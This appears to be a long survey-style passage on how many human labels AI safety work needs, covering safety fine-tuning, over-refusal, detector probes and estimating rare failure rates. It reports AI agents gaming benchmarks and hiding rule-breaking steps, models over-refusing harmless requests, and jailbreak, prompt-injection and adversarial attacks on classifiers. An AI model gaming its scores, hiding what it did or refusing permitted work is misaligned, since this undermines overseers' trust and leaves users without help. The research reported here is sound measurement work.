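A student may still fail to copy its teacher for other reasons. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), existing explanations usually assume that the student has more capacity than the teacher, is regularised more heavily, or stops training before it absorbs the teacher's errors. The paper looks for a mechanism that requires none of these differences. It starts with a linear regression setup in which teacher and student have the same capacity and the student trains to convergence on fresh examples labelled by the teacher.

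*Trust Functions* reports that a performance gap has persisted since 2023 between models trained on a weak teacher's labels and models trained on correct labels. Models trained by a weak teacher tend to inherit its systematic mistakes, and confidently wrong labels do more damage when the new examples differ from the old ones. The paper proposes learning which of the teacher's labels to trust, and describes this method as nearly lossless. This requires some evidence of which labels are correct, and a small set of careful human labels is one source.

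### Judging research proposals

The quality of a research proposal is hard to check, so judging proposals is a demanding test for a model that might replace human labellers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

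The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores implied the same preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, though with so few pairs its true accuracy could be about ten points higher or lower. Every other model scored within the range expected from guessing, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

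If all the errors were random, then by the earlier rule it would take 25 labels from a judge who is right 60% of the time to match one error-free label, and about 3.4 from a judge who is right 77% of the time. Seven model labels would then be worth about one expert label, and could be less expensive.

But the models' errors were partly systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Developers can reduce this effect by asking in both orders and averaging, as the researchers did when scoring the models. The models also tended to judge how well each proposal answered the original question, which the instructions told the researchers not to focus on. This tendency is harder to correct. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been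 right on only about four of the 18 pairs from the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort. Examples of researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' written explanations suggest that they often used the examples to guess which techniques a particular researcher liked, which would not help them judge new kinds of proposal.

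The human labels are also far from perfect. Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other on the same proposals only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion resolved some simple errors, such as a misread proposal, and keeping only strongly confident judgements afterwards raised agreement to 68%. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the discussion forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The 17-point difference between people and Fable 5 is therefore a difference in how well they predict quick expert judgements, and nobody has tested whether those judgements predict which research succeeds.

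### Improving behaviour that a benchmark can score

Models do much better when they can try an idea and measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work this way. The agents had to reduce ten known failures, including sycophancy, deception and hallucination, in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

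Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor and received scores on three to five benchmarks before trying again. The agents could not train on benchmark questions or on answers from a stronger model. For each benchmark, the researchers measured what fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the training had closed. They took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method scored zero if even one benchmark did not improve.

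For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The methods chosen for further testing reduced the failures in almost all the longer simulated conversations, and they still worked on larger models. Improvements on a single benchmark did not carry over in this way, so the variety of tests mattered.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. These participants submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents because only they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, and because their result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the participants received $150, so many attempts were affordable.

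In a separate trial, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 fine-tuned an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. The fine-tuned model scored almost as well as the released model on the same ten failures. Published training methods for open models use hundreds or thousands of times as much alignment data, but they aim to improve far more than ten measured behaviours.

People still had to use their judgement to choose the failures and decide how to measure them. Chen and colleagues also detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, which they excluded. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some concealed steps that broke the rules.

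### Whether a small human set is enough

The optimistic view is that human labels will become a small calibration set. People will write the standard, check examples of cases models get wrong, and inspect samples of the result. Skywork's second stage supports this view. When people judged random samples of its output, they agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it reversed, compared with 71% and 60% when two older reward models did the filtering together. Models can also cheaply relabel millions of comparisons if a developer discovers a mistake in the instructions, which would be infeasible with human labellers.

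Critics worry that models will copy human mistakes on a larger scale. If people disagreed with 14% of all 26 million labels that Skywork kept, they would disagree with about 3.6 million. Some of those disagreements would be differences of taste, and scattered mistakes would matter little in such a large dataset, but an agreement rate does not show whether the mistakes are scattered or share a cause.

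Mistakes in the gold set are the most serious, because the pipeline has no independent way to find them. Suppose annotators often prefer answers with dead web links, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. A reward model that shares this preference agrees with the gold labels, so the search for its weak spots misses these cases. The examples given to the labelling models then favour dead links. The gold reward model also rejects comparisons in which an earlier labeller correctly marked such an answer down, and reversing those labels makes them wrong. Skywork's rule that annotators must check facts with a search engine should prevent this mistake, but only because someone anticipated it.

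Whether a small set is enough therefore depends on whether people can label it correctly. An annotator can check most factual claims in a few minutes with a search engine. Expert judgement about open questions takes much longer. The scoring and discussion behind *TASTE* took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each of its 92 pairs, and other researchers would still reject almost a quarter of the labels.

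## How many labels specialised safety behaviours need

*TASTE* spent an hour of expert time on each label, which few projects can do. Published estimates of how many labels a safety behaviour needs range from about a hundred to more than a million. One reason is that some studies train a model to behave safely, while others train a detector, a classifier that recognises unsafe text so a developer can block or review it.

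The number of labels needed to train a detector is a poor guide to the number needed to train a model to respond safely. A detector only has to sort text into two classes, while a model has to judge whether a request is harmful, write a suitable response and stay useful on everything else. A model may also correctly recognise a harmful request and still comply.

Most studies of safe behaviour use demonstrations instead of preference labels. A demonstration gives the model a request and one complete, good response to imitate, so teaching the same behaviour with preference labels would probably take more examples than these studies used.

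### A few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) mixed between 100 and 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned three early open models on the combined data. The harmful requests came from Anthropic's red-teaming data. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe responses, most of which were refusals, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made the models substantially safer without significantly lowering their scores on standard tests.

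When trained on too many safety examples, the models also refused harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, such as "How can I kill weeds?" This *over-refusal* is the main drawback of adding safety data. Bianchi and colleagues tested for it with only 50 prompts, so they could detect large increases but not small ones.

Meta found a similar trade-off when it trained on human labels. In a *Llama 2* experiment, researchers kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added up to about 100,000 safety examples. As they added more, the model gave fewer very unsafe responses and its helpfulness scores held steady, but it refused more harmless prompts on sensitive subjects.

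Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, measured the early part of the curve in smaller steps. They took a version of Llama-3.1-8B that could follow instructions but had no safety training, and fine-tuned copies of it on 600 to 1,800 safety examples written by language models. They then tested each copy on 2,000 new harmful requests from the same source and 500 harmless requests that looked harmful. Other models judged the responses.

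| Safety examples | Unsafe responses | Number out of 2,000 | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | 55 | 11.4% |
| 800 | 1.85% | 37 | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 20 | 13.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.85% | 17 | 12.0% |
| 1,400 | 0.80% | 16 | 12.2% |
| 1,600 | 0.70% | 14 | 12.4% |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 14 | 12.2% |

The number of unsafe responses fell by 35 between 600 and 1,000 examples, but by only six more between 1,000 and 1,800. Li and colleagues conclude that the model had essentially converged by about 1,000 examples. But the last four rows differ by at most three responses, which could easily be chance, so the table doesn't show whether errors had levelled off or were still falling slowly.

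### Fewer harmful answers or fewer needless refusals

Li and colleagues used these results to build a dataset of 2,400 examples called Less is Safer. Half are harmful requests with safe responses, taken from the existing TRIDENT-Edge dataset. The other half are harmless requests that look harmful, with helpful answers. A language model rewrote each of these requests until a safety classifier flagged it but a stronger model still judged it harmless. A professional annotator checked 200 of them and approved 91%.

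The researchers compared this dataset with much larger ones, all made mostly by models. The table averages their results over six tests with harmful requests and five with harmless requests designed to provoke refusals.

| Training set | Llama: unsafe responses | Llama: needless refusals | Qwen3.5-9B: unsafe responses | Qwen3.5-9B: needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less is Safer, 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 9.7% | 15.9% |
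| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.0% | 5.1% | 35.4% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% | 40.3% |
| TRIDENT-Core, 26,000 | 2.5% | 50.7% | 3.9% | 37.4% |
| WildJailbreak, 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% | 28.5% |

Less is Safer had the best overall score for both models, because that score gives similar weight to unsafe responses and needless refusals. But Llama gave about twice as many unsafe responses after training on its data as after training on the 19,000 TRIDENT-Edge examples, and Qwen gave more than three times as many. The comparison may favour the smaller dataset, because Li and colleagues tuned the training settings for 2,400 examples. They also trained on WildJailbreak alone, whereas its creators mixed it with general instructions.

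The two TRIDENT-Edge rows are a better test of whether more data helps because both sets come from the same source. About eight times as many examples barely changed Llama's rate of unsafe responses but nearly halved Qwen's. The levelling off near 1,000 examples therefore doesn't occur in every model, even among models of similar size.

The better choice depends on how much worse a developer considers an unsafe response than a needless refusal. On Qwen, replacing Less is Safer with all of TRIDENT-Edge prevents about 7 unsafe responses per hundred harmful requests, but adds about 24 refusals per hundred harmless requests of the kind tested. If both kinds of request are equally common, the larger set is better when an unsafe response is more than about 3.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. If harmless requests are ten times as common, that threshold rises to about 35 times.

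Over-refusal depends more on which examples developers add than on how many. Li and colleagues trained one version of the Llama model on 2,400 harmful requests and another on 2,400 harmless requests that looked harmful. The first version gave unsafe responses to 2.1% of harmful requests and refused 56.5% of harmless ones. The second gave unsafe responses to 27.4% of harmful requests and refused 18.1% of harmless ones.

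In the smaller tests used to design the dataset, adding 1,200 harmless examples to 1,200 harmful ones cut needless refusals from 12.0% to 1.4%, while unsafe responses rose only from 0.85% to 1.10%. The test requests closely resembled the training data. On the five outside tests, the model trained on Less is Safer still refused more than a quarter of the harmless requests.

### Safe answers that are also informative

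A model can get a good safety score by refusing everything. It is harder to teach it to answer questions about self-harm or industrial waste usefully without giving dangerous details. Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Dialectics of Alignment*. They asked GPT-4 for responses that were both safe and informative, but it refused about 75% of the time, so they kept asking until they had enough such responses.

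They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, which had no safety training, on 800 or 8,000 of these responses. GPT-4o judged the results.

| Category | Safe responses, no fine-tuning | With 800 examples | With 8,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 9.2% | 20% | 75% |
| Drugs and weapons | 18.1% | 17% | 71% |
| Economic crime | 16.5% | 14.6% | 79% |
| Psychological harm | 20.5% | 12.4% | 71% |

Eight hundred examples achieved almost nothing in Hashemzadeh and colleagues' study, although the same number left Li and colleagues' model with under 2% unsafe responses. The harder goal may explain part of the difference, but the starting model may explain more, since Li and colleagues had already trained theirs to follow 52,000 ordinary instructions. With 800 examples, Mistral's safe responses scored below 2 out of 10 for informativeness, and Hashemzadeh and colleagues describe its output as irrelevant.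 Mistral may have needed many of the 8,000 examples just to learn to answer questions.

SafeMoE needed fewer safe examples. It trains a small add-on module on unsafe responses in each category, then uses 800 safe responses to train a router to combine the modules. The unsafe responses contain knowledge of the subject, which the router learns to use in safer answers. The method doesn't reduce the total amount of data, since each module trained on more than 10,000 unsafe responses. The harmful knowledge also stays in the modules, where anyone with access to the model's weights could recover it.

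The gains were uneven across categories, even when each had the same number of safe examples. The version in the next table had modules for four categories.

| Category | Safe examples in that category | Safe responses before | Safe responses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological harm | 200 | 20.5% | 93.7% |
| Economic crime | 200 | 16.5% | 86.9% |
| Cybercrime | 200 | 9.2% | 79.8% |
| Drugs and weapons | 200 | 18.1% | 73.5% |
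| Copyright | 0 | 27.1% | 96.0% |
| National security | 0 | 11.5% | 76.5% |

The model had no training examples about copyright, yet its answers on copyright ended up safer than its answers on drugs and weapons, which had 200 examples. Some of what it learned therefore carried over between subjects. A developer who divides labels equally among categories may collect too many for the easy ones and too few for those where the model still fails.

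### Predicting how many labels a detector needs

Wu and Wei (2026) give much more detailed curves for detectors in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. A *probe* is a small classifier whose input is a language model's internal activity as the model processes text. Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model has already done most of it. Developers have to train a new probe for each new model, so they need to know in advance how many labels each probe will require.

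Wu and Wei measured a probe's error as 1 − AUROC. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen unsafe example above a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives an error of 0.5, and an error of 0.1 means the probe ranks one pair in ten the wrong way round.

Researchers trained probes on 20 models from five families, with 32 to a million labels each. They had to build six new datasets because many public ones were too easy. On 7 of 14 public datasets, probes reached an error of 0.1 or less with only 32 labels. Simple classifiers that only counted words could also partly or fully separate the two classes in all 14. Probes may therefore need few labels on such datasets only because certain words reveal the class.

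The new datasets use pairs of examples that differ only in the part that decides the label. The truth dataset pairs the true statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army with the false statement that he served in the Marine Corps. The labels come from a public database of facts, so no person had to judge a million statements.

Two formulas describe the results. N is the size of the language model in billions of parameters, and D is the number of labels:

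E(N) = A × N^(−α)

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

E(N) is the error floor for a model of size N. The second formula starts at 0.5, the error from guessing, and falls towards E(N) as the number of labels grows. A, α and B are constants that depend on the task, the model family and the type of probe. For Qwen2.5 models on the truth task, they are about 0.15, 0.22 and 3,400.

Qwen2.5-7B has 7.62 billion parameters, which gives a floor of 0.096. The formula then predicts the following errors.

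| Labels | Predicted error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.319 |
| 10,000 | 0.140 |
| 100,000 | 0.101 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.096 |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 labels lowers the error by 0.039, but the next 900,000 labels lower it by only about 0.004. Using a larger model lowers the error more than those last 900,000 labels do. The predicted error floor is 0.083 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.058 for the 72B model.

Larger models also need fewer labels to approach their error floors. The probe's error fell halfway from chance to the floor with about 8,200 labels on the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and with 240 on the largest.

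Once there are many labels, the reducible error in the second formula is roughly proportional to 1/D, so halving it takes twice as many labels, rather than the four times as many needed under the square-root rate. On general harm and prompt injection, however, error fell much more gradually, and the formula was sometimes off by about 0.1.

The formula also underestimated the number of labels needed for Qwen2.5-7B on truth. It predicts an error of 0.15 with about 8,000 labels, but the probe needed 16,000. It predicts an error of 0.10 with roughly 120,000, but the probe's error was still above 0.10 with a million.

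Wu and Wei also tested whether formulas fitted to small models could predict the results for the next larger model. At the largest number of labels, 72% of predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error. Only 47% were that close across the whole range of label counts, which matters more when deciding how many labels to collect. The formulas are useful for comparing options, but a developer should add a generous margin to any label count calculated from them.

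One such comparison is between collecting more labels and moving to a larger model. The formulas predict that reaching an error of 0.13 on truth takes 14,900 labels with the 7B model and 7,230 with the 14B. Wu and Wei compared options by multiplying parameters by labels, and the formulas picked the option with the lower product in 33 of 45 cases. If people supply the labels, each one costs far more than running the model on it, which strengthens the case for the larger model. However, a developer who needs to monitor a particular model can't choose its size.

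The best type of probe also depends on the number of labels. The results above are for a probe that reads every layer of the model at every token (a piece of text, such as a word or part of a word). A simpler probe reads one layer at the last token. On Qwen2.5-32B, the larger probe was better than the simpler one only with more than about 9,100 labels.

### Labels needed for six kinds of detection

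The table gives the number of labels the larger probe needed to reach a given error, read from the measured curves for Qwen2.5 models. A dash means a million labels were not enough.

| Task | Error 0.15, 7B model | Error 0.10, 1.5B | Error 0.10, 7B | Error 0.10, 72B | Error 0.05, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 330 | 7,100 | 920 | 120 | 790 |
| Sycophancy | 1,400 | 130,000 | 3,000 | 780 | 2,200 |
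| Prompt injection | 1,600 | 270,000 | 8,200 | 1,300 | 83,000 |
| Truth | 16,000 | – | – | 2,900 | – |
| Jailbreak | 61,000 | – | – | 20,000 | – |
| Policy violation | 11,000 | – | 220,000 | 88,000 | – |

The general harm task is to decide whether a plainly worded request is harmful. In the jailbreak task, the same requests appear inside text meant to manipulate the model, and in the prompt-injection task, they appear inside data that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The sycophancy task is to decide whether an assistant is agreeing with a false claim, and the policy violation task is to decide whether content breaks a particular rule.

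Only the policy task relies heavily on human judgements. Its labels combine annotators' votes, categories from the source datasets and some labels generated by language models. For the three tasks based on harmful requests, Claude rewrote each request and wrote a harmless counterpart, and each example's label depends on which of the two it is. The label counts therefore apply to data that is cleaner and more evenly balanced than most human labelling would produce.

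### A few hundred expert labels for unsafe advertisements

Google has reported a large saving on real moderation work by replacing many crowdworkers' labels with a few from experts. joejoe1313 (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, summarises the method:

1. A language model with few or no examples labels a large pool of content.
2. Clustering finds confusing regions where examples labelled safe and unsafe overlap.
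3. Experts label examples from those regions.
4. Developers fine-tune a model on the expert labels, find new disagreements and repeat the process.

After five or six rounds, 250 to 450 expert labels had replaced about 100,000 from crowdworkers. A 3.25-billion-parameter model's agreement with the experts was 55% to 65% higher when it was trained on the expert labels than when it was trained on the crowdworkers' labels. The experiments cut the number of training labels 220- to 400-fold, far less than the 10,000-fold reduction in the title.

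KOCPC, a technology site, reports that the experts' kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, had to exceed 0.8 for the model to beat crowdworkers' labels. A kappa of 0.8 would mean agreeing on 90% of the advertisements if half were unsafe, but about 98% if only 5% were unsafe, because chance alone would then produce much more agreement.

Random mistakes by crowdworkers probably account for little of the saving. When two classes are equally common and labellers err independently at rate e, kappa equals (1 − 2e)². Matching one error-free label then takes 1/kappa labels, which is 1.25 at a kappa of 0.8 and 2.5 at 0.4. Raising kappa from 0.4 to 0.8 would therefore only halve the number of labels needed.

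Other factors must explain the rest of a 220-fold reduction in labels. Crowdworkers may have made systematic mistakes that more labels wouldn't fix, the selected examples may have been much more informative, or the first 100,000 labels may have been far more than the model could use. Google changed both who labelled the examples and how it chose them, so the overall result doesn't show how much each explanation contributed.

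The method is also limited to tasks where experts can reach the required agreement. The experts who compared research reports fell well short of it, even on law and regulation. Advertising experts can work from a written policy, which makes a kappa of 0.8 more realistic.

### Why some behaviours need far more labels than others

Labels can teach a detector which of the model's existing distinctions to use, but they can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Wu and Wei tested saved versions of OLMo-3-7B from different points in its original training, each with the simpler probe and a million labels. The probe's error on the truth task was 0.286 early in training, 0.151 at the end of the main stage and 0.111 in the finished base model. The probe design and number of labels stayed the same, so the improvement came from what the model had learned in its original training.

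The sycophancy task also suggests that a model needs fewer labels when it already knows the relevant facts. Wu and Wei built the task from the truth dataset but kept only facts that a very small model could already judge correctly. With the 7B model, the probe reached an error of 0.10 after 3,000 labels on this task, but a million labels were not enough to reach that error on the truth task. The two tasks also present the facts differently, so prior knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

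Unclear rules also increase the number of labels needed. In the policy task, both examples in a pair contain the same content, and only the rule changes. For example, one response explains how to get into an ex-partner's social media account, and the source lists it as cybercrime but not as physical harm. Annotators could reasonably disagree about other cases, such as whether stalking advice counts as psychological harm. Even with the 72B model, reaching an error of 0.10 took 88,000 labels. Wu and Wei suspect that these labels are noisier than the others. Splitting a vague rule into specific statements can help, as OpenAI did with its rule-based rewards.

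The number of forms a harmful request can take has an even larger effect. With the 72B model, the probe needed 120 labels to reach an error of 0.10 on plain requests and 20,000 when the same requests appeared inside jailbreaks, about 170 times as many. The jailbreak dataset uses 261 disguises, including codes that hide the words determining the label. A developer who tested only plain requests would greatly underestimate the number of labels needed in practice.

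Better coverage can also improve a model's behaviour without more examples. Li and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, such as one for biological weapons. They repeatedly chose the request that added the most new safety-related features per word. A model trained on 1,200 examples selected this way gave unsafe responses to an average of 8.9% of test requests, compared with 13.1% for a model trained on 1,200 examples chosen at random from the same dataset.

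Finally, the number of labels needed depends on how many false alarms a developer will accept. Users see false alarms as over-refusal, but detectors produce them too. Suppose a probe's scores for safe and unsafe text follow two bell curves of equal width, and its threshold flags 1% of safe text. With an error of 0.10, the probe catches about 30% of unsafe text, and with an error of 0.05, it catches half. Reducing the error from 0.10 to 0.05 on prompt injection took about 64 times as many labels with the 72B model, not counting those needed to check how often the finished system fails. Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high, since it would flag 100,000 of every ten million harmless messages.

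## How much checking it takes to show that a failure is rare

Training that makes a failure rarer also makes it harder to measure how often it happens. A sample of 300 responses will probably contain no failures whether the true rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The difference matters once a model is in wide use. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model that answers a million queries a day and fails on one in a million will produce about one harmful response every day.

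### What a clean test shows

Suppose reviewers check n randomly chosen responses, and each has an independent probability p of being a failure. The chance that all n are fine is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

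By the *rule of three*, if n checks find no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3/n. Three hundred checks with no failures therefore show that the rate is probably below 1%, and it takes 30,000 to show that it is probably below 1 in 10,000.

A model that only just meets the target will usually fail this test.

| True failure rate | Expected failures in 30,000 checks | Chance of a clean result |
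|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 97% |

If reviewers find one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim takes 47,000 checks.

Estimating a failure rate takes more checks than showing that it is below some limit. An estimate accurate to within about 20% requires roughly 100 failures, which means about a million checks if the rate is 1 in 10,000. Comparing two low rates also takes many checks. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned a model to write code that compares secret passwords without leaking information through its running time. Samples of 2,000 outputs from before and after fine-tuning typically contained no failures, so they could not show whether fine-tuning had helped. Showing that it had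 helped took a few hundred thousand outputs, which was feasible only because a program could check them.

### When reviewers make mistakes

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and reviewers catch every failure but wrongly flag 1% of safe responses. In 10,000 checks, they will flag about 100 safe responses and one real failure. Counting every flag as a failure would overestimate the failure rate about a hundredfold.

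When failures are rare, false alarms distort the estimated failure rate far more than misses do. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. If the true share is 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flagged items false alarms.

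Reviewing flagged responses a second time can remove most false alarms with little extra work. If the second reviewer also wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, independently of the first, only about one false alarm will remain beside the real failure. This takes 101 extra reviews, or 1% more work. But it can't recover failures that the first reviewer missed, and the second reviewer will miss some that the first caught. If each reviewer catches 90% of failures, only 81% will be flagged by both. The upper bound on the failure rate then becomes 3/(0.81n), which raises the number of clean checks needed from 30,000 to 37,000.

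Another remedy is to correct the estimate for known error rates, using a formula that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for AI judges:

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (r − f)

Here f is the share of safe responses that reviewers wrongly flag, and r is the share of failures they catch. A team estimates both from responses with trusted human labels. If f is 1%, r is 90% and reviewers flag 6% of responses, then the true failure rate is about 5.6%.

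The correction works poorly for rare failures. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the flagged rate is about 1.01%, and the formula subtracts an f of 1.00% from it. At the same flagged rate, an f of 0.98% would triple the estimate. Even if the team knows f exactly, it needs about four million checks to distinguish the true rate from zero, because the number of false alarms varies by chance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also reports that the correction becomes unstable whenever r − f is small, as it is for a weak judge.

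Missed failures are most dangerous when a test finds no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies an AI judge of customer transactions that recognised only about a fifth of failure patterns. If such a judge caught 20% of individual failures, a test that found none would need five times as many checks to support the same bound on the failure rate as a test whose judge caught every failure. The paper argues that a reported rate of zero gives no bound without independent human data, because the share of failures the judge misses would be unknown.

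Judges' errors also complicate claims that failures are common. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests drew at least one response that an AI judge called harmful. Even if every response were safe, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of the requests. But only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B drew a flagged response, so false alarms probably explain little of Llama's result unless the judge made many more of them on Llama's responses.

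### Redwood's experiment on descriptions of injury

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the main early attempt to reach a very low failure rate using human labels. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a language model added one sentence to a fan-fiction story. A classifier rejected any sentence that seemed to describe a character being injured, and the model tried again. A failure was a sentence that described an injury but was accepted by the classifier.

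The team trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples and used another 102,297 for validation. For the main test, two people labelled each of 100,033 new examples, and a third settled disagreements. The test alone therefore took about 200,000 judgements.

Without the filter, 2.4% of the test examples contained an injury. The first classifier missed two of those 2,447 injuries, and the team estimated that the filtered system would fail about 3 times in 100,000. Much of this roughly 800-fold reduction came from a very strict threshold. The classifier rejected any sentence it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury, which included a quarter of the harmless ones. People still rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones, but that might not hold for a task with fewer acceptable answers.

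The team then tried *adversarial training*, which means searching for the classifier's mistakes and training on them. Contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier accepted, and GPT-3 paraphrased some of these. Later, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The team replaced about 19,000 examples in the training set with these adversarial ones.

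| | First classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in the ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Estimated failures per 100,000 filtered outputs | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |
| Time to find a new failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find one without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, and they are too wide to show whether the average failure rate changed. If the true rates were 3.0 and 2.2 per 100,000, reliably detecting the difference would take about six million outputs from each system.

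Adversarial training made failures harder to find, but a contractor with the tool could still find one in under half an hour. At 2.2 failures per 100,000, someone reading random outputs would have to read about 45,000 to find one, taking 125 hours at ten seconds each. The average rate applies to ordinary stories, whereas a person searching for failures can keep changing the words until the classifier accepts an injury.

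The search times are an imperfect measure of reliability. Contractors could edit the added sentence as well as the story, so some of their examples may contain sentences that the model would almost never write. They also tended to find borderline injuries, and labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial examples, compared with 0.39% of ordinary ones. When the researchers used the tool with different tactics, they found more blatant failures. The doubling in search time therefore applies to these contractors and their methods, and a more skilled attacker might have been slowed less or more.

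Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, connect measuring rare failures with adversarial training, because developers who could estimate the probability of a failure that nobody had yet observed could train the model to lower that estimate. In small language models, they got better estimates by searching for inputs that produced a rare output than by extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both methods beat random sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. In its tests, the rare event is a particular output token, so nobody has to judge whether a failure occurred.

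### Sampling where failures are likely

A team that needs human judgement can use fewer labels by checking a larger share of suspicious responses than of other responses, then reweighting the results. Suppose a model writes a million responses, 100 of which are failures. A classifier marks 10,000 as suspicious, including 90 of the failures. Reviewers check 5,000 suspicious responses and 5,000 of the rest.

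The checkers should find about 45 failures in the suspicious group. Each response they check there represents two, so they would estimate 90 failures in the million responses, close to the true 100. Checking ten thousand responses at random would have found about one failure.

This saving doesn't extend to failures that the classifier misses. Reviewers will probably find no failures in the 5,000 responses they check from the 990,000 unsuspicious ones, but by the rule of three, that group could still contain almost 600. If reviewers do find one, it adds 198 to the estimated total number of failures, roughly tripling it, because each checked response represents 198. Showing that fewer than one in 10,000 of the unsuspicious responses fail still takes 30,000 checks that find no failures.

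At Pinterest, weighting the sample by a risk score raised the share of violations in it 6- to 11-fold in three policy areas. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, this weighting made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as ordinary weighting did, because a few items with low scores then had far too much influence on the estimate. When the classifier became less accurate, the estimates stayed unbiased but their intervals widened by up to 63%. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) proposes guarding against unreliable scores by dividing the responses into groups and favouring suspicious ones within each group.

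### Making the model fail more often

Another approach is to sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which Angell and colleagues create by shifting the model's internal activity towards harmful responses. They then weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version is 500 times as likely as the original to write a response, that response counts as 1/500 of a failure.

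Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. The method requires a reliable judge and access to the model's weights. It also assumes that the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested that last assumption. They reversed the changes that safety fine-tuning had made to a model's token probabilities, and kept going until failures became common. They labelled about 1,000 outputs at one setting and used the token probabilities of the failures to calculate how quickly the failure rate was changing. They then extrapolated back to the original model's failure rate, assuming that the logarithm of the rate followed a straight line.

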